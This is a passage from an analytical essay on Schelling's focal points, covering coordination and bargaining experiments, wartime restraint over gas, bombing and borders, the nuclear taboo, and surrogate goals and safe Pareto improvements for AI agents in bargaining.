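Now suppose one of the red blocks has a wavy grain, which a partner notices with probability p. A player who sees the grain can consider the rule "choose the wavy block". Only one block is wavy, so if both players follow this rule whenever they see the grain, it works exactly when the partner has noticed it too. Its chance of success is therefore p, which beats the yellow rule if p is more than a third. Being unique helps an option only if the partner notices what makes it unique.

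A detail that only some people notice can also make a group worse at coordinating. Suppose each player independently notices the grain with probability 0.4. Those who see it choose the wavy block and match 40 per cent of the time, which is better than the one-third rate when nobody sees the grain. Those who miss it still choose yellow, and match only if their partner also misses it and picks the same yellow block, which happens 20 per cent of the time (0.6 × 1/3). The average over all players is 28 per cent, which is below one-third. The grain raises the average only if the probability of noticing it is above a half.

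If two parties notice entirely different things, both can reason perfectly and still choose different options. Suppose they must pick the same block from a cyan triangle, a cyan diamond and a lavender triangle. Someone who sees only colours will choose the lavender triangle as the odd one out, while someone who sees only shapes will choose the cyan diamond for the same reason. Neither will find the mistake by thinking harder, because neither sees the attribute the other is using. Similarly, one army might treat the edge of a tribe's grazing land as an obvious line, while the other sees only open desert and crosses it without knowing.

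Charness and Sontuoso (2019), in *The Doors of Perception*, used blocks like these in an experiment. A computer showed pairs of people the same six blocks, then selected three one at a time. Each person won $1.25 if both chose the same block. In the basic version, participants described the blocks in their own words, estimated how others would play, and then chose. Most behaved as if colour was what mattered, and fewer as if shape was.

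In a second version, the experimenters also asked how likely it was that other participants had noticed the blocks' colours, shapes and order. The questions could make a person aware of an attribute they had overlooked, but gave no information about what anyone had noticed. These participants chose the odd colour significantly less often, and each tended to favour the attribute they thought others were likely to notice. In further versions, the experimenters described the blocks to everyone by a single attribute, and participants matched more often.

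It helps if everybody shares one description of the situation. Privately drawing people's attention to several features can weaken their reason for using the one they saw first. Something similar happened in Schelling's tax puzzle, when extra facts about the taxpayers led people away from the proportional split. A government that wants a limit to hold therefore has an interest in making sure the other side describes the situation in the same terms, which it can't assume just because the limit looks obvious at home.

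### When the players want different matches

In all these games the players had nothing to disagree about. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested whether a salient label still works when each player prefers a different match. In one game, they asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student must both go to the Sears Tower or both to the AT&T Building across the street (instructions in the *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”*). In one version, a match at either building pays each player $100. In another, a match at the Sears Tower pays one player $110 and the other $100, and a match at the AT&T Building reverses these amounts.

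*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes an experiment in which two players each chose X or Y and were paid real money if their choices matched. When every match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time. When the experimenters raised one player's payoff from each match to $5.10 and left the other's at $5, the expected matching rate fell to 38 per cent. It was 46 per cent when the larger payoff was $6 and 47 per cent when it was $10, still below the 50 per cent expected if players had tossed coins.

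The matching rate was lowest at $5.10, where the payoffs differed least. Greed doesn't explain this, because most players on each side chose the option that paid the other player more. X got 52 per cent of all choices and the matching rate was 38 per cent. If there were equal numbers in each role, roughly 77 per cent of those who would get less from X chose it, against about 27 per cent of those who would get more. At $6 and $10, players failed to match for the opposite reason, as most on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

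Level-by-level reasoning can produce this reversal. Suppose a player thinks there is a 53 per cent chance that the other will insist on their own larger payoff. If the larger payoff is $5.10 and the smaller is $5, giving way earns 0.53 × $5, or $2.65 on average, while insisting earns 0.47 × $5.10, or about $2.40, so the player gives way. If the larger payoff rises to $6, insisting earns $2.82 and becomes the better choice. The labels X and Y don't affect this calculation, because in the version of the theory that Crawford and colleagues proposed, players use labels only to break ties, and here the payoffs are unequal.

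If that were true of conflict in general, it would be a serious problem for Schelling's theory, since belligerents almost always prefer some limits to others. Higher stakes would not necessarily solve the problem. When Parravano and Poulsen tripled the payoffs in a later experiment, people chose the salient label more often when their interests agreed, but not when they conflicted.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, consider the tie-breaking account too extreme, and cite two games from an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden. Each game had three unlabelled options. The first paid 10 units to one player and 9 to the other, and the second reversed those amounts. When the third option paid 9 and 8, only 5.6 per cent of people chose it, but when it paid 9 to both, 69 per cent did. The third option was unique in both games,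 but only the 9 and 8 version gave one player less than they would have got by accepting the option the other player preferred.

### Claims on a table

In a matching game, two people choose from the same menu of settlements, each labelled X or Y, which is an odd way to present a dispute over property. For *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game that looks more like a real division. The players see a square grid with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs worth stated amounts of money lie between the bases. Without communicating, each player claims as many discs as they like. If they claim no disc in common, each keeps what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

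With two discs, a player who claims neither earns nothing, and claiming both is almost as pointless, so each player effectively has to claim one disc and hope the other player claims the second. Strategically this is the same as Crawford and colleagues' game. But when each base has a disc nearer to it, players have an obvious rule, which is to take the disc on their own side. The experimenters compared these layouts with others in which both discs were equally far from the two bases. The table gives the percentage of the available money that players could expect to collect, which in a two-disc game is close to their chance of reaching agreement.

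| Value of the two discs | Discs equally far from both players | One disc nearer each player |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| £6 and £5 | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| £8 and £3 | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| £10 and £1 | 35.0% | 36.9% |

Position helped a great deal when the discs had equal values. It still helped significantly when they were worth £6 and £5, a proportionally larger difference than the ten cents that had ruined coordination on X. At £8 and £3 it helped a little, and at £10 and £1 it had no significant effect. Schelling was right that a cue with no bearing on the payoffs can lead people to accept a smaller share. But he expected the need to agree to override the conflict, and in these games it did so less as the conflict grew.

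Isoni and colleagues suggest several reasons why position still helped players coordinate when their interests conflicted, while the label X did not. In the matching game, players compare whole settlements, each of which shows that one person gets more than the other. At the table, they think about which objects to claim. The label X is an arbitrary tag on an option that is already complete, whereas nearness is part of the activity of claiming. Nearness also connects a particular person with a particular object, and may bring to mind ordinary ideas of ownership. The words "claim" and "agreement" may remind players of real bargaining too. These reasons are plausible, but the two designs differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which matters most.

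If these explanations are right, the table is the better guide to limits on war. A border is more like the near disc than the letter X, because it marks which side belongs to which government, and people already have habits and expectations about what belongs to them. The rule "no gas" is less like the disc, because it applies identically to both sides and assigns nothing to either.

### What makes conflict so disruptive

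Players who want different matches also end up with unequal payoffs, and either the disagreement or the inequality could make it harder for them to coordinate. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the two with the pizza night game. A husband and wife must meet at one of two pizza restaurants. The wife enjoys pizza more than the husband does, so she comes out ahead wherever they meet, but neither of them cares which restaurant it is. Players of such games agreed less often than players with equal payoffs, but more often than players who wanted different matches, even when one player got 17 and the other 4. Wanting different matches reduced agreement more than inequality did.

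Governments seldom know exactly what a limit is worth to the enemy, so the conflict might distract them less than it distracts laboratory players who can see both sides' payoffs. Isoni and colleagues tested this idea by hiding some of the values. They had expected ignorance to remove the problem, but it did not. When players knew what each disc was worth to themselves but not to the other player, they did no better than players who knew there was a conflict, and perhaps worse. They did not ignore their private information, even though it was no use for coordinating. When neither player knew any exact values, the position of the discs helped more, though still less than when players knew there was no conflict.

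Conflict also seems to change how people think. Van Elten and Penczynski studied players' reasoning directly and found more team reasoning when interests coincided and more level-by-level reasoning when they conflicted. People may start out looking for a solution that both can use, and fall back on predicting the other player's choice once they see that their interests conflict. Sitzia and Zheng found that groups of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly. This is encouraging for governments, which usually decide in committees.

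Cues that single out a player may be stronger than cues that single out an option. Cooper and colleagues had pairs play a game in which one match paid the first player 600 points and the second player 200, and the other reversed the amounts. Without any cue, the players reached the first player's preferred match 19 per cent of the time. When the first player moved first but the second couldn't see the move, that rose to 62 per cent, though the second player's payoffs were the same and the only new information was who had moved first. When the first player could send a non-binding message announcing a choice, the figure was 96 per cent. A belligerent may therefore get its preferred limit merely because it is seen to act or speak first.

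Two cues can also point to different divisions. In an early experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two people could share £10 by pooling their playing cards to make four aces, and each demanded a share without consulting the other. When each held two aces, 95 per cent asked for £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, about half on each side still asked for £5. A third of the players with one ace asked for only £2.50, the share proportional to their aces, but just 12 per cent of those with three asked for their proportional share of £7.50. Another 24 per cent of the players with three aces asked for £6, apparently as a compromise. Contributing more aces gave these players a recognised argument for a larger share, but most asked for less than it would have justified.

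Communication changes which cues matter. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), players could make and revise visible claims for 90 seconds. They first made sure that no money went unclaimed, then made their shares as equal as possible. Position mattered mainly when several divisions were equally good on both counts, and then it influenced who got the larger share. Schelling had argued that a cue that would settle a silent game should also settle talks with a deadline, because such talks must end in a last moment when neither side can reply. The results suggest that enemies who can talk may instead agree on something quite different from what they would have settled on in silence.

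### Leaving the other player's disc alone

In the games so far, a player who claimed the other's disc usually lost everything, so anyone who recognised the dividing line had a reason to respect it. Isoni and colleagues published a companion experiment in 2025 that removed that reason by changing one rule. If both players claimed the same disc, neither got it, but each kept any disc that they alone had claimed.

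Suppose a £6 disc lies near player A and a £5 disc lies near player B, who claims only the £5 disc. If A claims only the £6 disc, both get what they claimed. If A claims both discs, A still gets £6 and B gets nothing. If B had left the £5 disc unclaimed, A would have got that too. Claiming everything can never cost a player money and may gain some, but if both players do it, both get nothing. Level-by-level reasoning recommends claiming everything, whatever the layout, while team reasoning recommends dividing the discs.

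The 100 participants each played 24 such games without learning the results in between. Depending on the game, between 35 and 63 per cent of them claimed every disc, and the share exceeded half in only four games. Most of the others claimed one side of the most nearly equal split of all the money. Players also claimed nearby discs more often than distant ones. Some may have left discs behind simply because they disliked taking everything, but the preference for nearby discs suggests that many players were also using the layout to avoid conflicting claims.

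This is closer than the earlier games to the problem of keeping to a limit, because a player could see where the line was and cross it without penalty. Many people kept to it, but in 15 of the 24 games, more people claimed everything than claimed one of the nearly equal shares. In the games with two discs, the proportion who took everything rose with the difference in value and reached 63 per cent when the discs were worth £10 and £1.

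## Whether salience explains restraint over gas, borders and nuclear weapons

When war broke out in September 1939, Britain and Germany both accepted three limits: they would not use poison gas or bomb civilians away from the battlefield, and their submarines would not sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people on board. The limit on submarines broke down within weeks and the limit on bombing within a year, but the limit on gas lasted until the end of the war.

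*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares three limits on fighting because they had so much in common. They arose between the same two countries in the same war, so different stakes can't explain why only the limit on gas held. Both governments recognised all three limits and wanted them to last, even though their planners thought each forbidden method had military value. Something other than recognition must have kept the two sides from using gas.

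### Three limits in one war

Schelling's account suggests that the gas rule lasted because it was the simplest, an explanation Legro did not include among the theories he compared. The more complicated submarine rule let captains sink merchant ships only after searching them and providing for the crew, which exposed the submarine to aircraft and warships. The bombing rule allowed attacks on military targets and, generally, on people who worked directly for the war effort. Bomber crews in 1940 could also miss by twenty miles, so people on the ground could not easily tell a deliberate breach from a navigation error.

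The limit on gas outlasted the other two, as it should have if simple rules last longest. But complexity had little to do with how the submarine limit broke down. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Hitler hoped to avoid a wider conflict with Britain and America, and the submarines had gone to sea with strict orders to obey the rules. The captain said he had taken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging and showed no lights, but neither was true. The evening was clear, and he was close enough to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns.

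Three months later, the British submarine *Salmon* came within 2,000 yards of the German liner *Bremen*. Its captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as international law required, and a German aircraft then chased the submarine away. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the captain could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning. The two captains were subject to the same rule and had similar opportunities, but only the British captain followed it.

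### What the armed forces wanted to do

Legro's explanation is organisational culture, meaning the beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight. German submarine crews had trained to attack merchant shipping and to take every opportunity. The Royal Navy built its plans around battleships and regarded submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. The first ship a British submarine sank in the war was another British submarine. Legro finds this unsurprising because the Royal Navy used its submarines against warships and other submarines.

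He explains the bombing of cities in the same way. British bombers hit Mönchengladbach in Germany on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and four days later the British government approved a bombing offensive. The Germans did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly thought somebody had lost his head under the pressure of the battle for France. Then, on 24 August, twelve German bombers aiming for aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London overshot and bombed the city, killing four people. Churchill ordered a reprisal the next day, and about 100 aircraft set out for Berlin. The exchange of raids that followed ended any hope of restraint.

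The Royal Air Force had taught since the First World War that bombing could win wars by breaking the enemy's morale. Its chief, Hugh Trenchard, put the effect on morale at twenty times the physical damage. The Luftwaffe had mainly prepared to support the army. So the accidental bombing of London gave the British air force a reason to carry out a strategy it already believed in, while the raids on Germany in May had not given the Luftwaffe a similar reason.

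Churchill probably had good reason to suspect an accident, because a raid by twelve aircraft that did light damage did not look like a deliberate start to bombing capitals. But he had already asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September. Another theory is that he bombed Berlin to draw German bombers away from British fighter bases, but there is little direct evidence for it. Because the breach might have been an accident, he could choose how to treat it.

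The months between May and August are also relevant to Schelling's worry that enemies who lose one limit may not find another. Britain was already bombing Germany, but a restraint on bombing capital cities remained, which was simple and easy for both sides to recognise. It worked as a fallback for about three months, then broke down after one stray raid.

The limit on gas held despite much more serious incidents. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed and injured German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the high command decided that it did not have enough objective evidence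 and dropped the matter.

In December 1943 German aircraft bombed an American supply ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, and gas spread through the harbour and town. About 1,000 civilians died in the raid, as well as soldiers, and many of these deaths were from contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the medical reports, and when they could no longer keep the accident secret, they prepared a statement that their policy was still not to use gas first. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told the German commander that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

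Schelling expected the first breach of a limit to do the most damage, but German soldiers died of gas in the first month of this war and the limit held for more than five years. He could reply that these incidents changed nobody's expectations because both sides blamed them on accidents or local commanders. That is true, but both sides had to be willing to see them that way. Churchill, for example, did not dismiss the raid on London, though he had similar grounds for doing so.

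Legro compares his theory of organisational culture with three others in seven cases. In his table, organisational culture is right in all seven, and the traditional view that armed forces always push for escalation is right in three. The other two theories are Clausewitz's idea of friction, which holds that accidents in war are largely random, and the security dilemma, which holds that governments escalate when they fear what will happen if the enemy strikes first. Each gives a definite prediction in six cases and is right in two of them.

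That score makes the theory look stronger than it is. Legro had to decide what each service's culture was, and historians disagree about some of these cultures. He notes that Williamson Murray thinks the German air force strongly emphasized strategic bombing. If Murray is right, Germany's restraint in May 1940 becomes a case against the theory. The comparison also concerns how governments responded to accidents, so it doesn't test whether fear of retaliation kept them from deliberately starting a gas war.

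### Fear, stigma and the later uses of gas

The usual explanation for the restraint over gas is deterrence, since each side had gas and expected the other to reply with it. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), Legro accepted that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. He added that many of Germany's newest chemical agents were not ready for delivery when the war began, that raw materials grew scarce, and that early victories with ordinary weapons made gas seem less necessary.

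British policy towards Japan shows that deterrence explains only part of the restraint over gas. By 1942 the British had reports that left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The army advised ignoring them, because retaliation might lead Japan to use gas in India, which was poorly protected. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, so fear of Japanese gas can't explain why the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

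Deterrence also has trouble explaining the contrast between gas and bombing. Britain and Germany could each retaliate if their cities were bombed, but that threat did not stop either of them for long. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone does not explain the non-use of either chemical or nuclear weapons, and that moral norms must be part of the explanation.

Richard Price, a political scientist who has written a history of the stigma on chemical weapons, thinks the stigma built up over time. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a radio history programme, recounts his view that people became used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs during the twentieth century, but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies went without using gas, the more people believed that nobody should use it. Governments that did use it denied doing so, which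 helped to mark its use as abnormal.

In both Price's history and Schelling's account, the limit on gas grows stronger the longer it lasts. They differ on why governments comply. For Price, a government that feels the stigma holds back because it thinks gas is wrong or because others would condemn it. On Schelling's account, it needs only to expect that its enemy will treat any use of gas as ending the understanding between them.

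Later wars test these explanations better than the Second World War does. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and gassed Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. "No gas" was as simple a rule as it had been in 1939, and the Geneva Protocol still outlawed gas. But Iran had far less ability to retaliate in kind, and other governments did little to punish Iraq. Deterrence explains this better than salience or stigma, neither of which explains why the limit held in Europe in the Second World War but failed in the Iran-Iraq War.

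In August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed many people in suburbs of Damascus held by Syrian rebels, who could not reply in kind. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, described it as the first major deadly chemical attack in an armed conflict for about 25 years. The United States and other countries had not acted after more than 100,000 casualties in the same war, but they did after this attack. Salience and stigma both help to explain why outsiders responded to gas. The clear line against gas did not prevent the attack, but it made the attack much harder for other governments to overlook.

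The war in Ukraine raises the question of whether "no gas" is still a simple rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas and other riot-control agents as a method of warfare, but lets police use them against crowds. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot-control agents on the battlefield, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denied it. Later that year the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, reported finding the tear gas CS in samples from the front.

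Tear gas lets an army test the limits of the rule against gas, much as the child in Schelling's story put only his feet in the water. A commander can use it to drive soldiers out of a dugout and say that police use it every day. The convention's drafters saw this danger, so although they allowed tear gas for policing, they banned it in war altogether, which kept the battlefield rule simple. If the accusations of its use in battle are right, a clear rule has again failed to restrain an army that expected little punishment for a small breach.

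### Borders that follow older lines

Borders allow a broader test than gas, because there are many more borders than wars in which the combatants had gas. When a country breaks up, the new states could divide the land by nationality, along mountains that are easy to defend, or along the old line between two provinces. If salience matters, the provincial line has the same advantage as the 38th parallel in Korea, because both sides already know it.

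Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders of the twentieth century that resulted from secession, partition or the use of force. They found that states mostly followed earlier administrative frontiers rather than the distribution of nationalities or the most defensible ground. They argue that using an old frontier settles the immediate bargaining over where the border should go and gives both sides a line on which they can continue to coordinate afterwards.

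Borders that followed older frontiers led to fewer territorial disputes, and the disputes that did arise over them were much less likely to turn into military confrontations. The second finding is especially relevant to the authority of a limit, because the governments involved already disagreed about the territory and so had some reason to cross the line.

However, nobody assigned borders to countries at random. Two governments that part on good terms may keep the provincial boundary, and may then stay at peace because they were already on good terms. A border drawn by force may run wherever the armies stopped, and it leaves a loser who wants the land back. These histories, rather than the lines themselves, could explain some of the difference between old and new lines.

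An old frontier also has practical advantages unrelated to its salience. Roads, courts and tax offices have developed on either side of it. Trade recovers faster after a country divides if the new border follows an older one, which gives people on both sides a material reason to leave it alone. Under the legal principle of *uti possidetis*, new states inherit the administrative boundaries they had before independence, but governments have not applied it consistently. After the First World War, for example, strategic, economic and ethnic considerations all influenced where the new boundaries went.

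*History as a Double-Edged Sword* (2017) compares three reasons why old boundaries might matter in later disputes. A government may find it easier to justify a claim by pointing to a former border. The land around an old border may be valuable, so states keep fighting over it. Or people may keep coordinating around the old line long after it stops being official. The article argues that this last mechanism is essential to the connection between historical boundaries and disputes.

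If salience explains restraint over borders, an old border can cause conflict as well as prevent it. Suppose a peace treaty puts the border twenty miles east of a former frontier. The state that lost the strip has a ready-made demand, because the former frontier shows everybody exactly how much it wants and where it might stop. The problem is worse in a region that has had several frontiers, since each government can choose the one that suits it and still appeal to history.

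The evidence on borders supports Schelling more strongly than the evidence on gas does. Governments keep returning to lines that their predecessors drew for other purposes. But a government might leave an old border alone out of habit, legal duty or economic interest, and these motives would produce much the same pattern as salience.

### Taboo, tradition and the bomb

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war in the more than eighty years since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Schelling wrote his appendix on nuclear weapons on the premise that none had been used since Nagasaki, and in a 1980 preface he was thankful that the appendix was not out of date. The record is reassuring, but it is a single case, and several explanations fit it equally well. They differ mainly in what they imply about when restraint would weaken.

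| Explanation | Why governments hold back | When restraint should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence** | They fear nuclear retaliation | The enemy has no nuclear weapons and no ally who would use them |
| **Taboo** | They believe that using the weapons is wrong | People stop believing it is wrong |
| **Tradition of non-use** | They value the expectation that nobody will use the weapons | One use seems worth more than the expectation it would destroy |

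The political scientist Nina Tannenwald is the best-known proponent of the taboo explanation. Schelling preferred the term "tradition", because a tradition does not depend on moral belief. A government could think nuclear weapons no worse than firebombs and still refrain from using them because it benefits when nobody does.

Deterrence explains much of the nuclear restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when each could destroy the other. It is a less convincing explanation where the enemy had no nuclear weapons. The United States fought a long war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union fought one in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents who could not have replied in kind. Fear that another nuclear power would step in may have contributed, so these wars do not rule out deterrence. But if a taboo or tradition against using nuclear weapons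 also restrained states, it would have mattered most in wars like these.

Researchers have surveyed the public to try to find out how strong the nuclear taboo is. According to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), people who hold a real taboo against an act do not easily change their minds about whether it is wrong when its advantages and disadvantages change. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans hypothetical scenarios in which a nuclear strike had a greater or smaller military advantage over a conventional one. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and people's answers depended largely on how useful the weapons would be.

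Sagan and Valentino followed this in 2017 with a scenario that resembled President Truman's choice in 1945. In it, the United States was at war with Iran and could either invade and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or destroy an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon and kill about 100,000 civilians. More than half of the Americans who read this version preferred the nuclear strike.

Leaders have also expected the use of nuclear weapons to provoke opposition abroad. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC 68, an American policy paper of 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of Western Europeans would doubt it was just. However, survey experiments in the United States and India, described in a Lawfare article, found that people supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country as readily as by their own. Between 37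 and 54 per cent approved even when a foreign country carried out the attack. None of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence about attitudes to a war in which the enemy could retaliate with them.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys put people in fictitious situations without real political stakes or context. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 American presidential election, using statements Donald Trump had actually made about nuclear weapons. The objection is serious because survey respondents who favour a strike don't have to order it or answer for it. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of the debate over non-use, calls the evidence for a limited role of norms in public attitudes "impressive, if contested".

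Even if people would approve of nuclear strikes as readily as the surveys suggest, this is stronger evidence against a taboo than against a focal point. The surveys measure whether people find a strike acceptable, not whether they see nuclear weapons as a separate category and expect others to do the same. Somebody might support a nuclear strike because it would cross a well-known limit and shock the enemy into surrender. In a survey closer to Schelling's prize exercise, respondents would say which limit they expected the enemy to recognise and what they thought would follow if one side crossed it.

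Still, a tradition restrains leaders only if they care about keeping it. If voters would reward a leader for a useful nuclear strike, the leader needs other reasons to preserve the tradition. Those reasons might be strong for a government with the world's best conventional forces, which has much to lose if the use of nuclear weapons becomes ordinary. A government losing a conventional war may value the tradition much less.

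*Nuclear Shibboleths* notes that engineers are making accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons, which could help distinguish between the explanations for restraint. A weapon that destroys less and may spare civilians could make use more likely if governments have held back because of the destruction nuclear weapons cause, but accuracy should make little difference if they have held back because any nuclear explosion crosses the line. The record so far cannot show whether governments would treat a precise nuclear weapon like any other.

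### A line that both sides can see

In the historical cases, it is hard to separate where a limit lies from why anyone keeps to it. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, separated these questions by including a limit in a game-theoretic model. They call it a saliency, after Schelling, and define it as a real or psychological barrier that meets two conditions: both sides know whether anyone has crossed it, and crossing it substantially escalates the conflict.

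One player, the Challenger, decides whether to start a conflict. The other, the Defender, can give in, resist at the same level or escalate by crossing the line. If the Defender resists at the same level, the Challenger can leave the conflict limited or cross the line. If the Challenger crosses, the Defender must either accept defeat or start an all-out war by crossing it too. Both players prefer peace to limited conflict, and limited conflict to all-out war, but the Challenger would rather win by escalating than stay in a limited conflict.

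Suppose each player knows the other's preferences. Once a limited conflict has begun, the Challenger will stop at the line only if the Defender would fight an all-out war rather than accept defeat. But a Challenger who knows that the Defender will resist, and will also match any escalation, does not start the conflict, because it prefers peace to a limited war. So under these assumptions there are no limited wars. Either the peace holds or the Defender gives in at once.

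Limited wars become possible when the Challenger is unsure about the Defender. In the typical case, the Challenger expects the Defender to give in. When the Defender resists instead, the Challenger stays behind the line because it fears the Defender would match any escalation. Kilgour and Zagare give the Korean crisis of 1950 and the Gulf War as examples. Their result depends on the assumption that both sides prefer peace to a limited war, which is not always true.

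The players can see the line equally well in every version of this game, but whether they cross it depends on what each believes the other would do next. The historical record supports no stronger claim for salience. Salience helps to explain why states return to old provincial frontiers, and why firing a few gas shells counts as the same offence as firing many. It does much less to explain why Germany and Britain refrained from using gas while Iraq did not.

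Salience may still contribute to restraint indirectly, by making threats easier to understand. A government cannot deter an enemy from crossing a limit that the enemy doesn't recognise, and it will struggle to punish a breach if its allies can't agree that one has occurred. A clear line solves both problems, but it isn't enough to produce restraint. Someone must also be able and willing to respond to a breach, or the side that would gain from crossing the line must have its own reason not to.

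## What two agents must agree on before a surrogate can absorb a threat

A limit reduces the harm in a conflict only while both sides keep to it. A surrogate goal, such as preventing the creation of a platinum sphere, is meant to reduce the harm even when bargaining fails and one side carries out its threat. This works only if the threatener knows about the surrogate goal, believes the other agent has it, and finds it at least as good a target as that agent's original goals.

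### Why a threat would move

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a firm threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a competitor leaves the local market. If the competitor's owner has instructed her agent to care as much about the firm burning $100 as about it spending $100 on the ads, the firm can threaten to burn the money instead.

In this example, the owner is Alice and her rival is Bob. Leaving the market would cost Alice $200 and earn Bob $150. The ads would cost her $400 in lost trade. Her agent gives in to such threats 70 per cent of the time, and Bob always carries out a threat that fails.

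| | Bob threatens to run ads | Bob threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in (70%)** | Alice loses $200, Bob gains $150 | Alice loses $200, Bob gains $150 |
| **Agent refuses (30%)** | Alice loses $400, Bob loses $100 | Alice loses nothing, Bob loses $100 |
| **Average** | Alice loses $260, Bob gains $75 | Alice loses $140, Bob gains $75 |

The surrogate saves Alice $120 on average and costs Bob nothing. It doesn't stop the extortion, since she still loses $200 whenever her agent gives in.

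The example works only if the agent gives in equally often to both threats. But it may know that burning money can't hurt Alice, and so refuse that threat more often. If it refused 60 per cent of the time, Bob would earn nothing on average from threatening to burn money, and would go back to threatening ads. If it refused only 10 per cent of the time, he would earn $125 and have a reason to make more threats. Baumann therefore wanted surrogates to be threatener-neutral, making threats neither more nor less attractive. He thought that if a surrogate made threats less attractive, threateners might punish Alice for adopting it by harming what she really values.

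If the surrogate is exactly neutral, Bob is indifferent between the two threats, so he might still choose the ads. DiGiovanni suggests giving him a small incentive to threaten to burn money instead. Alice's agent could treat a threat to burn $99 exactly as it treats a threat to spend $100 on ads. Bob would then earn 30 cents more on average by choosing the surrogate threat.

### What the threatener has to believe

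Bob chooses his threat according to what he thinks Alice cares about. In Baumann's story of the platinum sphere, Alice might only pretend to care about the sphere. If Bob believes her, he threatens to make it and she can ignore him; otherwise, he threatens her life. Alice might also adopt the surrogate but fail to convince Bob that she has. He then threatens her life, and because she still values it, she responds as she would have without the surrogate.

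Once Alice hates platinum spheres, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites threats. Announcing the change before making it is easier. She also has a reason to drop the new goal later, or to protect it with another surrogate, so she needs a way to commit to keeping it. An AI system might avoid these difficulties if its developers gave it the surrogate from the start and let other parties inspect or simulate the system.

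Some promises are easier to check than others. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that rest on promises of a checkable kind: if a player breaks them, others can tell by watching the game. One example is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. If someone breaks a promise not to use a weapon, the other side can see it. A promise to give in 70 per cent of the time is harder to check, because a single refusal is consistent with keeping it.

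The surrogate must also be separate from the real goal. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her.

### A war with the army removed

Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out a two-sided version. Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. If both raise armies, the payoffs are:

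| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3 each (war) | Aliceland 2, Bobbesia 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | Aliceland 0, Bobbesia 2 | 1 each |

If neither country raises an army, the payoffs are the same except that competing demands don't lead to war, and each country gets 1. If only one country raises an army, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. A commission left to itself will therefore always raise an army.

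The parliaments can do better by forbidding armies but rewarding their commissions as if each side still lost 3 when both make competing demands. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain just as hard. But when their demands would have led to war, two unarmed leaders now meet in the desert, and each country actually gets 1.

In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. War breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country's payoff averages 0.75. Removing the war raises that average to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because each country gains 4 whenever a war would have occurred and loses nothing otherwise.

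Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one. Without that condition, a country could raise an army, take the desert and gain 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and binding, so the arrangement has an authority that Schelling's tacit limits lacked.

The argument also assumes the commissions will play two games with the same payoff structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that focal points give a reason to doubt this, because context and labels can affect what people choose. Suppose the armed commissions would avoid war because both expect Aliceland, with its famous army, to make the demand. Without armies, that expectation might disappear and both might demand the desert, which would give Aliceland 1 instead of 2. The change would then not be safe for Aliceland, even though nobody fought.

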